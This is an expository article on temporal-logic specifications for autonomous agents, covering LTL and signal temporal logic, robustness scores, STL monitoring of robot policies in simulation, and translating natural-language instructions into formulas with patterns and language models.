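# Temporal-logic specifications for autonomous agents: from stated goals to verifiable constraints

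## How a logic of time describes what an agent should do

A temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as that something must eventually happen, must never happen, or must happen before something else. Engineers use these logics to write specifications for autonomous agents such as mobile robots, self-driving cars and programs that act without a person at the controls. A specification states precisely which behaviours are acceptable, and in this field it is a temporal-logic formula. A formula's meaning is exact enough for a computer to check a design against it or search for a plan that satisfies it. The usual starting point is linear temporal logic (LTL), which treats time as a single line of steps.

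Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005), in *Hybrid Controllers for Path Planning*, describe earlier motion planning as concentrating on reachability, that is, on getting the robot to a place. Many jobs require more. A delivery robot in an office corridor, for example, might have to collect a parcel at point A, bring it to point B, and stay off a patch of wet floor. The goal state "the robot is at B" leaves out the pick-up. The goal state "the parcel is at B" covers the pick-up but not the wet floor, because the final state does not record where the robot drove earlier. Goal states also leave out deadlines unless the state includes a clock, and they cannot describe an indefinite patrol, which has no final state.

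A score does somewhat better, because the designer can subtract points for each second on the wet floor and add points for a delivery. But gains can offset losses in the total, so with badly chosen weights the best-scoring route runs straight through the water, even though the robot should never enter it. Order is also hard to express, because the robot earns the same points for standing at B whether or not it has been to A, unless the designer adds a memory of that visit to the state.

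A temporal-logic formula is true or false of an agent's whole course of behaviour, so it can express order, repetition and prohibition directly. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) list several such requirements for a single office robot: survey every room periodically, recharge between rounds, carry any dirty cup to the kitchen, keep off the epoxy floor, and visit the kitchen every hour and the other rooms every other hour.

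### From tense logic to robots

The operators of temporal logic come from philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999), the logician Arthur Prior developed what he called tense logic from the early 1950s, largely because he wanted a clearer way to argue about determinism, divine foreknowledge and human freedom. Prior gave propositions a tense, so the same sentence can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. His four operators were P ("at some time in the past"), H ("always in the past"), F ("at some time in the future") and G ("always in the future"). Hans Kamp added "since" and "until" in his 1968 dissertation.

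Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) brought the idea to computer science. Until shortly before then, work on program correctness had assumed that a program has a beginning and an end, and is correct when it turns the right inputs into the right outputs. But an operating system should run indefinitely, so, like the patrolling robot, it has no final output to judge. Pnueli instead built his account on two notions. Invariance means that a property holds throughout an execution. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another will follow, as when every request to an operating system eventually gets a response.

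He needed only F and G for these two notions, and he acknowledged what they left out. It takes a more complicated statement to express fair treatment of two users who request the same resource, or whether the system will respond within ten milliseconds or ten seconds. He set aside the question of response time. *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991) describes his logic as elegant but too weak to describe a program completely, and lists "next", "until" and "since" among the operators that others added. Today's LTL has "next" and "until" as well as F and G.

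Pnueli defined a system broadly enough to include programs that drive robots, which he mentioned, but all his examples were ordinary programs. Later work applied temporal logic to actual robots. Antoniotti and Mishra (1995), in *Discrete event models+temporal logic=supervisory controller*, worked on generating controllers automatically and used a walking machine as the test case. Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005), in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots*, used model checkers (programs that search a finite model for behaviours of a given kind) to find a discrete plan that satisfies a formula. They then translated the plan into continuous motion that is guaranteed to satisfy the same formula. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, addressed robots that react to sensor input. Their method takes a model of the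 robot, a class of admissible environments and a task in a fragment of LTL, and produces a controller guaranteed to accomplish the task in every environment in that class.

### Trajectories, propositions and labels

A trajectory is the record of an agent's states or actions over time. The delivery robot's trajectory is a curve through the corridor. LTL works on a trace, which is a trajectory made of discrete steps, so the curve must first be converted into a trace. This conversion requires two things.

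An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". "Atomic" means that it does not break down into simpler statements. "The light is green or red" is not atomic, because it combines "the light is green" and "the light is red". If AP is the set of atomic propositions and X is the set of states of the world, a labelling function L: X → 2^AP assigns to each state the set of propositions that are true there. Many states share a label. For example, every spot in the kitchen within range of the wifi router gets the label {kitchen, wifi}, so the logic does not distinguish between those spots.

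As the robot moves, the labels it passes through form the trace. In the office example of Tumova and colleagues, one tour starts at the charger and produces the trace {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi}, {room, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, and so on. Propositions can also describe things the robot does not control, such as whether there is a cup on the table.

The office trace gains a step only when some label changes. Another common convention samples the state at regular intervals, so a robot that lingers in the kitchen produces {kitchen, wifi} many times in a row. The same drive can therefore satisfy a requirement like "the meeting room comes directly after the kitchen" under one convention and violate it under the other. Anyone who writes about "the next step" has to know which convention the trace uses.

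Traces in LTL are infinite, which suits a robot that patrols indefinitely. If a robot finishes its job and parks, one can repeat the last label forever to make its trace infinite. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) also lists variants of the logic for finite traces.

### What the formulas mean

LTL builds formulas from atomic propositions. Every atomic proposition is a formula. If φ and ψ are formulas, so are ¬φ (not φ), φ ∧ ψ (φ and ψ), X φ (next φ) and φ U ψ (φ until ψ). "Or" and the arrow → for "if … then" can be defined from "not" and "and" in the usual way.

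Write a trace as σ₀, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, where each σᵢ is a set of propositions. The meaning of a formula at step i is then:

- A proposition p holds at step i when p is in σᵢ.
- ¬φ holds when φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ holds when both parts do.
- X φ holds at step i when φ holds at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ holds at step i when there is some step j ≥ i at which ψ holds, and φ holds at every step from i up to, but not including, j.
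- F φ (eventually) is short for "true U φ". It holds at step i when φ holds at i or at some later step.
- G φ (always) is short for ¬F¬φ. It holds at step i when φ holds at i and at every later step.

The trace as a whole satisfies a formula when the formula holds at step 0.

Two details confuse newcomers. The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") requires ψ to hold at some point, so it is false if ψ never does, even if φ always holds. The future also includes the present, so F b ("eventually b") already holds for a robot standing at B. Philosophers mostly use the strict reading, on which "eventually" means later than now, but Pnueli chose the inclusive one, which became standard in computer science.

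Now the delivery robot. Let a mean "the robot is at A", b "the robot is at B" and w "the robot is on the wet floor". The requirement becomes

F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬w

F b means that the robot is at B now or later, so a ∧ F b holds at a step where the robot is at A and is at B at that step or later. F(a ∧ F b) requires such a step to exist, and G ¬w requires every step to be dry.

Suppose the corridor between A and B is two lanes wide and water covers one lane. The robot starts away from both points, drives to A, passes through the middle stretch and parks at B. The table gives the formula's value when the robot takes the dry lane and when it takes the wet one.

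| | Step 0 (start) | Step 1 (at A) | Step 2 (between) | Step 3 onwards (at B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dry lane: labels** | none | a | none | b |
| F b | true | true | true | true |
| a ∧ F b | false | true | false | false |
| F(a ∧ F b) | true | true | false | false |
| G ¬w | true | true | true | true |
| **Wet lane: labels** | none | a | w | b |
| F(a ∧ F b) | true | true | false | false |
| G ¬w | false | false | false | true |

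On the dry lane, both halves of the formula are true at step 0, so the trace satisfies it. On the wet lane, the delivery half, F(a ∧ F b), is also true at step 0, but G ¬w is false because w is true at step 2, so the whole formula is false. Both runs end in the same state, so a goal state could not distinguish them. On both lanes F(a ∧ F b) becomes false after step 1, when the robot has left A for good, but this doesn't affect the result because only the formula's value at step 0 determines whether the trace satisfies it.

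### Common shapes

Practical specifications reuse a few patterns. Tumova and colleagues list most of the following, as do Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023).

| Shape | Formula | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | G ¬p | never touch an obstacle |
| Reach | F p | get to the checkpoint |
| Visit in order | F(p ∧ F q) | go to A, and to B after that |
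| Not before | ¬q U p | do not enter B until you have been to A |
| Patrol | G F p | keep coming back to the kitchen |
| Settle | F G p | reach the charger at some point and stay there |
| Respond | G(p → F q) | after every call, go to the caller |

The patrol and settle patterns differ only in the order of the operators G and F. Patrol, G F p, requires a visit at or after every step, and therefore infinitely many visits. Settle, F G p, requires that p eventually become true and stay true. The two ordering patterns also differ in what they allow. A robot that visits B, then A, then B again satisfies F(a ∧ F b) but violates ¬b U a, which forbids visiting B before A.

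Larger specifications join these shapes with "and" and "if". Yin and colleagues call F Goal ∧ G ¬Bad the reach-avoid task, and the delivery formula is a reach-avoid task with an order added. A richer case from Wongpiromsarn and colleagues has a robot moving among six regions, C0 to C5, that sometimes receives a PARK signal from outside. It must visit C5 infinitely often, and go to C0 at some point after each signal:

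G F ¬park → (G F C5 ∧ G(park → F C0))

The part before the arrow is an assumption about the environment, namely that the signal is absent infinitely often. If the signal eventually stays on forever, the formula is true whatever the robot does. If the assumption holds, a robot that circles through all six regions forever satisfies the formula. A robot that only moves back and forth between C0 and C1 responds to every signal but never reaches C5, so it violates the formula.

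LTL counts steps rather than seconds, so it cannot directly express "within five minutes". Signal temporal logic can, because it works on real-valued signals with time bounds. LTL also evaluates one trace at a time, and a trace records only what the robot did, not what it could have done. This is too little information for a requirement that Yin and colleagues mention, that a robot should at every moment have an escape route to a safe region, without having to take it. Branching-time logics can express this requirement because their formulas range over the tree of possible futures.

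### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so a finite piece of behaviour is enough to show a violation. For example, the robot violates G ¬w as soon as it drives onto the wet floor, whatever it does later. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so no finite piece of behaviour can show a violation. For example, a robot that has not gone to A after an hour can still satisfy F(a ∧ F b) by going to A and then to B.

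Safety and liveness properties differ in what a finite observation can confirm or refute. Watching a robot for a day can refute a safety property but never confirm it, since the robot may drive into the water tomorrow. One delivery confirms F(a ∧ F b), but no amount of waiting refutes it. The patrolling property G F p is a liveness property that a finite observation can neither confirm nor refute.

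Many useful formulas combine safety and liveness. The complete delivery formula is neither a pure safety property nor a pure liveness property, because the robot can violate it by touching the water or by circling forever on dry floor. The formula ¬b U a is also a mixture. The robot can violate it at a definite moment, by entering B before A, or without any definite moment, by never going to A. "Deliver eventually" is a liveness property, but "deliver within twenty steps" is a safety property, because any failure is definite by the twentieth step. This is one practical reason to put deadlines into specifications even when nobody cares much about the exact number.

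### Verifying, synthesising, monitoring

The same formula can be used for three different jobs. One is verification, which takes an existing model of a system and checks whether every trace the model can produce satisfies the formula. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe the answer as either yes or a counterexample, meaning a trace that breaks the specification. If the model of the delivery robot allows it to drift from the dry lane into the wet one, the counterexample is the wet-lane trace in the table, which shows an engineer what went wrong and when.

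Synthesis takes a formula and a model of the robot and its surroundings, and computes either a plan or controller that makes the formula true or evidence that none exists. A solution exists if water covers one lane of the corridor between A and B, but not if it covers the whole corridor and there is no way round. Computing this in advance avoids sending out a robot that will get stuck.

Monitoring needs no model. A monitor is a program that reads a system's trajectory as the system runs and reports whether the formula is satisfied, violated or still undecided. On the wet lane it can report a violation at step 2. On the dry lane it can report at step 3 that the delivery half is satisfied, but it can never report that the whole formula is satisfied, because G ¬w stays undecided for as long as the robot runs.

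Verification and synthesis give a stronger result than checking the one run that happened, because they cover every behaviour of the model. But the guarantee applies only to the model, and correctness is defined only relative to the properties someone wrote down. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues make both points explicitly.

That last point is why verification is kept separate from validation. Verification checks whether the system meets the formula, while validation checks whether the formula expresses what people wanted. A system can pass verification even when the formula fails validation. In the delivery example, the robot was required to collect a parcel, but a means only that the robot is at A. A robot that drives to A, leaves the parcel there and continues to B along the dry lane provably satisfies F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬w. Further checking against this formula won't reveal the mistake. Somebody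 has to compare the formula with the job, and people also make mistakes when reading formulas. The fix is to redefine a as "the robot is at A with the parcel on board", which works only if the robot has a weight sensor or something similar to set the label.

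## Signal temporal logic: deadlines, quantities and a margin of satisfaction

The label "at B" in the delivery example is derived from a measurement, but it is the same for a robot one centimetre short of the line as for one at the other end of the corridor. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the measurement. Maler and Nickovic introduced it in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004) as a language for checking real-valued signals. Nickovic explains in his thesis that he turned to the easier task of monitoring individual runs because formal verification of continuous systems was still very difficult.

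### Formulas with numbers in them

An STL formula describes a signal x, which gives the agent's state x(t) at every time t ≥ 0. Its simplest conditions have the form μ(x(t)) ≥ 0, where the predicate function μ maps each state to a real number. For "stay at least 1 m from the person", μ is the distance to the person minus 1. For "be within 0.5 m of the 5 m mark", μ is 0.5 − |x − 5|.

Formulas combine these conditions with ¬, ∧ and a version of "until" that carries a time interval. Their meaning at time t is:

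- A basic condition holds when μ(x(t)) ≥ 0, and "not" and "and" work as they do in LTL.
- φ U_[a,b] ψ holds when ψ holds at some time between t + a and t + b, and φ holds from t until then.
- F_[a,b] φ holds when φ holds at some time between t + a and t + b.
- G_[a,b] φ holds when φ holds at every time between t + a and t + b.

There is no "next" operator, because continuous time has no next instant.

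The interval counts from the moment when the formula is evaluated, which need not be the start of the run. This matters when operators are nested. The office robot that must visit the kitchen every hour has the requirement G F_[0,60] kitchen, with time in minutes, which means that at every moment the next visit is at most an hour away. Putting the interval on the wrong operator gives G_[0,60] F kitchen, which a single visit next year would satisfy. Nesting also affects how much of the signal is needed to evaluate a formula. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (Haghighi, Mehdipour et al., 2019) gives the example F_[0,5] G_[0,10] p, which requires p to become true within 5 time units and then stay true for 10. Its horizon, the length of signal needed to settle the formula, is 15.

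### What the extra expressiveness costs

Metric temporal logic (MTL) lies between LTL and STL. It adds time intervals to the operators but still builds formulas from true-or-false propositions. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) notes that LTL is the part of MTL in which every interval runs from 0 to infinity. One can in turn treat MTL as the part of STL that uses propositions in place of numerical conditions.

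The richer logics are harder to reason about. For LTL, verification and synthesis are generally decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer, and engineers usually do both by searching finite graphs or solving games on them. For STL, both problems are generally undecidable. Tumova and colleagues present MTL as a compromise because it still allows discrete graphs and games, but full MTL is undecidable over infinite timed sequences. One cause is that it allows exact intervals, as in "exactly ten seconds later". A restricted version called metric interval temporal logic bans such intervals, which makes some problems decidable, and Nickovic built STL as an extension of that version.

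Checking one recorded run against a formula with bounded intervals still takes only arithmetic. Planning with STL is harder, and people mostly fix a finite horizon and treat the problem as optimisation.

### Robustness

A yes-or-no answer discards useful information when the quantities are continuous. If the requirement is x ≤ c, a value just above c and a value far above c both count as violations. Donzé and Maler make this criticism in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), and they add that the constants in formulas and models often come from guesswork. Fainekos and Pappas show two signals that both satisfy "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units", but one does so by such a small margin that a little bounded noise makes it fail.

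Their remedy is a number called robustness. They measure the gap between two signals by the largest difference at any moment. The robustness degree of a satisfying signal is then its distance from the nearest signal that violates the formula. In practice one computes an estimate of this number by working up through the formula. Donzé and Maler state the rules for STL, writing ρ for the score:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
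|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | μ(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two |
| F_[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| G_[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U_[a,b] ψ | the largest value, over t′ from t + a to t + b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ, ·) before t′ |

A positive score means that the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it violates it. This holds for a basic condition, which is true when μ is positive and false when μ is negative. Negation reverses both the sign of the score and the truth value. The score of an "and" is the smaller of its two parts' scores, which is positive exactly when both are. The score of an "or" is the larger, which is positive exactly when at least one is. "Always" is a long "and" over times, and "eventually"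 is a long "or". So if the signs are correct for the parts of a formula, they are correct for the whole.

A score of exactly zero does not settle whether a formula is satisfied. If μ is 0 at the moment of evaluation, the condition holds and its negation fails, but both score 0. Donzé and Maler treat zero as satisfied by convention. Buyukkocak, Aksaray and Yazıcıoğlu (2021) do the same in *Control Synthesis using Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Integral and Derivative Predicates*, though they acknowledge that zero is in general inconclusive. This convention wrongly counts the negated condition as satisfied. It can also fail without negation when time is unbounded. Fainekos and Pappas discuss the signal e^(−t), which approaches 0 but never reaches it. "Eventually x ≤ 0" is false of this signal, but its margins rise towards 0, so its score is 0.

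Fainekos and Pappas prove that the recursive score never exceeds the true distance. A positive score r therefore guarantees that the formula remains true if every predicate function stays within r of its original value at every moment. The score can be smaller than the distance. For example, when x is 2, the formula "x ≥ 0 or x < 0" has a score of 2, but the true distance is infinite because no signal could violate the formula.

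### A robot, a person and a five-metre mark

A robot drives along a corridor. It must be within 0.5 m of the 5 m mark at some time in the first 5 s, and it must stay at least 1 m from a person throughout. With x for its position and d for its distance to the person, both in metres, the formula is

F_[0,5](0.5 − |x − 5| ≥ 0) ∧ G_[0,5](d − 1 ≥ 0)

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
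| Position x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 − \|x − 5\| | −4.5 | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | **0.1** |
| Distance d | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| d − 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | **0.3** | 0.8 | 1.5 |

"Eventually" takes the largest number in its row, so the goal scores 0.1. "Always" takes the smallest, so the clearance scores 0.3. The conjunction takes the smaller of these, so the whole formula scores 0.1. If the robot had stopped at 4.3 m instead, the goal and the whole formula would both have scored −0.2, however far away the person was.

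The 0.1 is a length in metres. If the robot's true position and the person's true distance each differ from the recorded values by less than 10 cm at every reading, the run still meets both requirements on those readings. A position sensor with an error of 15 cm would leave it uncertain whether the run met both requirements.

The readings come once a second, though, and the formula covers every moment in between. The distance to the person fell by 0.8 m in the first second, so it can evidently fall at 0.8 m/s. At that rate it could have dropped from 1.4 m after second 2 to 0.95 m and recovered to 1.3 m by second 3, a violation that would not appear in the table. Fainekos and Pappas deal with this by requiring that the signal can't stray further between samples than the robustness computed from the samples. Here it can, so one would have to sample more often or bound the speeds more tightly.

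Even with perfect sampling, the score has two defects. The first is that it reflects only one critical moment of one requirement. If the person had stood 4 m away for the whole run, the clearance score would rise from 0.3 to 3, but the total would stay at 0.1. The total would also be 0.1 if the robot had come as close as 1.1 m. Once the goal is the tighter requirement, a planner cannot raise the score by giving the person more room. Similarly, "eventually" counts only the best moment for the goal. A robot that reaches 4.6 m early and waits there gets the same 0.1 as one that arrives at the last second.

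The second defect is that the score depends on units. Suppose someone writes the goal in centimetres, as 50 − |x − 500|, and leaves the clearance in metres. The same runs satisfy the formula, because multiplying a predicate function by a positive number never changes its sign. But the goal now scores 10 and the clearance 0.3, so the total is 0.3 and depends on the clearance from the person instead of the distance to the goal. Few people would mix two units of length like this, but a formula that limits distance, speed and contact force together has no common unit, so the minimum compares metres with newtons.

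### Margins in time

The score above also doesn't measure how close the robot came to missing its deadline. Donzé and Maler show this with three signals that must be positive at some time within an interval. One is positive for most of the interval, one has a single short spike, and one becomes positive just before the interval ends. All three reach the same maximum, so they get the same score, even though a slight delay would make the last one fail.

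They address this with a second kind of robustness, measured in time. For a basic condition, the backward-looking score is how long the condition has had its current truth value, and the forward-looking score is how long it will keep it. Both are positive if the condition is true and negative if it is false. The rules for the operators stay the same. If the backward-looking score is s, delaying events by less than s leaves the verdict unchanged. The forward-looking score gives the same guarantee for events that come early.

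If the corridor robot drives at constant speed between readings, it crosses the 4.5 m line at about 4.83 s, so its margin on the deadline is about 0.17 s. If it had reached 4.6 m at second 3 and waited, the margin in space would still be 0.1 m, but the margin in time would be at least 2 s. Donzé and Maler also combine the two measures by fixing a margin in space, say 5 cm, and computing how much the run can be delayed while keeping it.

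### Averages and totals

Several researchers have replaced the minimum and maximum with functions that account for the whole run. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, rescale every signal to lie between −1 and 1 to remove the units. For "and", if all the parts have positive scores, they add 1 to each score, take the geometric mean and subtract 1. If any part scores zero or less, they add up only the negative scores and divide by the number of parts. "Always" applies the same rule across time steps. When at least one score is positive, "or" and "eventually" average the positive scores, counting the others as zero.

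If 0.1 and 0.3 are scores that have already been rescaled, the average combines them into about 0.20. Raising the clearance score from 0.3 to 0.8 brings the result to about 0.41, so giving the person extra room now improves the overall score. The sign still shows whether the specification is satisfied. A requirement that the robot meets comfortably cannot make up for one that it breaks, since 0.9 and −0.1 combine to −0.05. In the simple points system, by contrast, enough deliveries could make up for a drive through the water. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends the idea to continuous time with the same soundness theorem.

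With averaging, the score no longer measures a margin. A run with scores of 0.1 and 0.8 gets 0.41, and a run with 0.3 on both requirements gets 0.3. The average ranks the run that nearly failed higher, though the other has three times the slack on its worst requirement. Mehdipour and colleagues argue that averaging gives a better margin against disturbances. That may be true of typical runs, but averaging loses the guarantee that the minimum provided. Logically equivalent formulas can also get different scores. "A and (B or C)" means the same as "(A and B) or (A and C)", but when A, B and C score 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the first formula scores 0.37 and the second 0.25. Rescaling also requires someone to choose a range for each signal, which brings back some of the arbitrariness of choosing units.

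Haghighi and colleagues define a cumulative robustness that sums the margin, instead of averaging it, over all the times at which an "eventually" condition holds. In their example, a signal must enter the band between 1 and 3 within ten steps. Two signals both have an ordinary robustness of 1, but the one that enters the band sooner and stays longer has a cumulative robustness of 7.5, against 2.5 for the other. They also tested two controllers, one maximising ordinary robustness and the other cumulative robustness, on a simple system that had to keep returning to two regions. Without noise, both met the specification. With random disturbances, the first met it in 10.5% of simulated runs and the second in 44.9%. The second controller still failed in more than half the runs, and Haghighi and colleagues offer the test only as a sign of potential.

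Cumulative robustness breaks the link between the operators, because "always" no longer equals "not eventually not", and the writer has to avoid a negated "eventually" altogether. The positive score is also zero for every violating run, near miss or not, so it gives a search no direction until the search has found a run that works. Haghighi and colleagues get round this by using the ordinary score first and switching afterwards. (Both scores also have sharp corners, which solvers commonly smooth out with approximations.)

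Another option is to keep the score and change the formula. If the robot must stay at the mark, one can require F_[0,5] G_[0,2] rather than rely on the score to reward waiting. For totals, Buyukkocak and colleagues add predicates that integrate a quantity over a time window, such as "cover at least 11 m in the last 10 s". A required amount belongs in the formula because a cumulative score can favour runs that do more but can't guarantee a given amount.

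### Scoring robot policies with SPECOLA

Robotics researchers usually compare learned policies, the trained programs that turn camera images and an instruction into movements, by success rate. Success rate is the share of runs that pass the simulator's built-in check. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that attaches STL monitors to simulators and reports robustness at every step. The tool's operators refer to the past, so G_[0,1s] means "throughout the past second" and the monitor needs no future data. In 36 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, monitoring lengthened the control loop by about 18% and did not change the robot's actions.

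Some of their results cast doubt on the success check itself. In one task the robot must put a chocolate pudding in a basket. One policy succeeded by 0.056 mm and another failed by 14.9 mm, although the two puddings ended up in nearly the same place. The tool also found a clear success in this task, at +57.9 mm, and a run at −448.5 mm in which the robot put a juice carton in the basket instead. A success rate counts each of these pairs as one success and one failure.

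In another task, the robot must put two mugs on two plates, with each mug's centre less than 30 mm from the centre of its plate. Of the policies tested, VLA-Adapter succeeded in all 50 runs and π0.5 in 45. All five failures missed the threshold by less than 4 mm, and in each, both mugs were resting on their plates. If these runs count as successes, the two policies tie. The researchers used the robustness score to find the five recordings to watch, but the score didn't establish whether the runs should count as successes, since it measures distance from the same questionable threshold.

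The monitors also showed that some runs counted as successes may not be genuine, because the benchmark stops as soon as the mugs are in place. Mensah and Kress-Gazit let 47 successful runs of a third policy, OpenVLA-OFT, continue for another second, and the goal held for the whole second in only 16. In one run, the gripper was still holding the mug when the check passed, and the robot then lifted it again by 26.5 mm.

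For a bowl-stacking task, they scored each requirement separately. The benchmark had given all six of π0.5's failures the same partial score of 15 out of 100, but the separate scores showed that in one failure the robot had stacked the bowls properly but hadn't returned its arms, while in another it had returned its arms but the bowls had tipped over. Reporting the scores separately is a simple way to avoid both defects of the minimum, and suits this task because its requirements mix centimetres with degrees.

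The last case concerns something that the success check never looked at. The task was to turn on a stove and put a pot on it, and the monitors applied a contact-force limit of 140 N, which Mensah and Kress-Gazit took from a standard for collaborative robots. OpenVLA-OFT exceeded it in 42 of its 49 successful runs and π0.5 in 47 of 50. In every case the robot was pressing the stove button, so nobody was at risk, and most of the excesses were brief. They therefore wrote a second formula, with f for the force:

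(f < 280) ∧ F_[0,0.5s](f < 140)

The force must stay below 280 N and must have been below 140 N at some moment in the past half second. This rule allows short peaks but not long presses. Only 15 and 12 of the successful runs violated it. The robots' behavior did not change between counts, so the drop came entirely from the decision about which presses matter.

All of these scores come from simulators, where the monitor can read exact positions and forces once per action. Sensors on a physical robot deliver readings late, at different times and with errors, and Mensah and Kress-Gazit leave that problem to future work.

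## Turning a stated goal into a formula

Someone who knew the logic had to write every formula so far, but most people who give instructions to robots don't know it. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes writing formulas as one of the two main bottlenecks in applying formal methods, along with scalability. Researchers have tried three ways around this: giving people patterns to fill in, having a language model translate ordinary sentences, and inferring the formula from demonstrations of the task.

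### Filling in a pattern

Researchers have catalogued common types of requirements. Matthew Dwyer and colleagues published a catalogue for software verification in 1999, and Claudio Menghi and colleagues later derived 22 patterns for robot missions. Each entry pairs a type of requirement with a formula with blanks to fill in.

Take the instruction "keep out of the server room until you have collected the badge". It fits the pattern for avoiding something until an event has happened, with the template ¬p U q. The writer puts server_room in place of p and badge in place of q, where badge means that the robot has the badge, and gets

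¬server_room U badge

Dwyer's version of this pattern uses "weak until" (W) instead of U, which doesn't require the awaited event to happen. The formula p W q means (p U q) ∨ G p. A robot that never collects the badge and never enters the server room violates the formula with U but satisfies the one with W. U is right if collecting the badge is part of the job, and W is right if it is only a condition for entering the room. The instruction doesn't specify which, so the writer of the formula has to decide.

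Some tools, such as the robot-programming toolkit LTLMoP and NASA's requirements tool FRET, let people write in a restricted form of English instead of writing formulas. A FRET sentence has fixed places for parts such as the condition, component, timing and response, as in "whenever low_battery the robot shall within 5 minutes satisfy at_charger". Each place has one meaning, so a program can build the formula mechanically. With time in minutes, this sentence becomes G(low_battery → F_[0,5] at_charger). But users have to learn which sentences the tool accepts. In *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025), English, Simon and colleagues consider that too much to ask of people without a technical background.

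Patterns can also store expert knowledge. Schön and colleagues wrote a set for a rover that works in a mine, including one for blasting. Its second half, with a deadline of 60 seconds, is

G(explosive → (¬deadline_60 U ¬blast_zone))

LTL cannot express durations in seconds, so a clock outside the logic controls the proposition deadline_60. After the rover places a charge, it must be out of the blast zone by the time that proposition becomes true. But "until" imposes nothing once its second part has come true, so the template doesn't stop the rover from leaving the zone and driving straight back in. An expert has to get a pattern right only once, but any mistake in it affects every command that uses it.

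A catalogue of patterns also covers only what its makers anticipated. Schön and colleagues chose eight patterns for a dataset of 678 instructions to a mobile robot after looking at the formulas they would need, and these patterns could express all but four of the instructions. One of the four was G ¬(house_4 ∧ p_bottle_2), which forbids picking up bottle 2 at house 4.

### Translating ordinary sentences

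A program that translates free text into a formula has to find the propositions, choose the operators that connect them, and tie each proposition to something the robot can observe.

English and colleagues give the example "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there." The translator has to recognise that "it" is the asset and "there" is 24th avenue, or it will create propositions for things that don't exist. Earlier systems had a GPT model rewrite the sentence with placeholders, but English and colleagues found that the model sometimes changed other words too. In one case it dropped "eventually", which the formula depended on. They instead trained BERT, which can label words without rewriting the sentence, to give each word a number. Words outside any proposition get 0, and "asset" and "it" both get 2.

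On three datasets of robot instructions, BERT labelled between 97% and nearly 100% of sentences correctly, compared with 84% to 98% for the GPT models. The gap was wider for longer sentences. When a sentence contained 11 to 15 propositions, GPT-4's accuracy fell to around 70%, while BERT's stayed above 95%.

A language model chooses the operators by writing the formula one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary before each choice. Grammar-constrained decoding removes the tokens that cannot come next in a valid formula. After F, for example, the next symbol can be a proposition, an opening bracket, ¬ or another operator such as G, but not ∧ or a closing bracket. A small program tracks the position in the grammar and sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. In GraFT, a system by English and colleagues,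 this leaves between 1 and 20 candidates out of about 32,000.

GraFT uses the same filter in training. A model learns by reducing the loss −log p, where p is the probability it gives the correct token. Suppose p is 0.5 and ungrammatical tokens share another 0.3. Removing them raises p to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.34. The model doesn't have to learn to avoid tokens that the filter removes, so training concentrates on choices between valid symbols, such as F and G.

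The filter guarantees a well-formed formula but not the right one. For example, G F kitchen (keep returning to the kitchen) and F G kitchen (eventually stay in the kitchen) are both grammatical. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) measured validity and correctness separately on 70 requirements. With a plain prompt, the open model Qwen2.5-14B wrote valid formulas for 95.7% of them and correct ones for 68.5%. Putting the grammar in the prompt and constraining the output to it raised validity to 97.1% but lowered correctness to 50.0%. The grammar text probably caused the drop, since adding it to the prompt without constraining the output lowered correctness to 34.2%.

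Worked examples helped much more. LTLGuard looks up similar requirements whose formulas are known and adds them to the prompt. With these examples, constrained output and error messages from a parser, but without the grammar text, Qwen2.5-14B reached 78.6%, and Mistral-7B rose from 7.1% to 40.0%.

Tying propositions to the world receives less attention, because most tests supply the propositions or take them directly from the wording of the instruction. Schön and colleagues use a handwritten rule that turns "street 5" into street_5. The rule finds every proposition needed in 98.2% of the instructions and fails on the rest because of typos and inconsistent names. A robot still needs a labelling function that makes street_5 true in the right place, which a translation test doesn't check.

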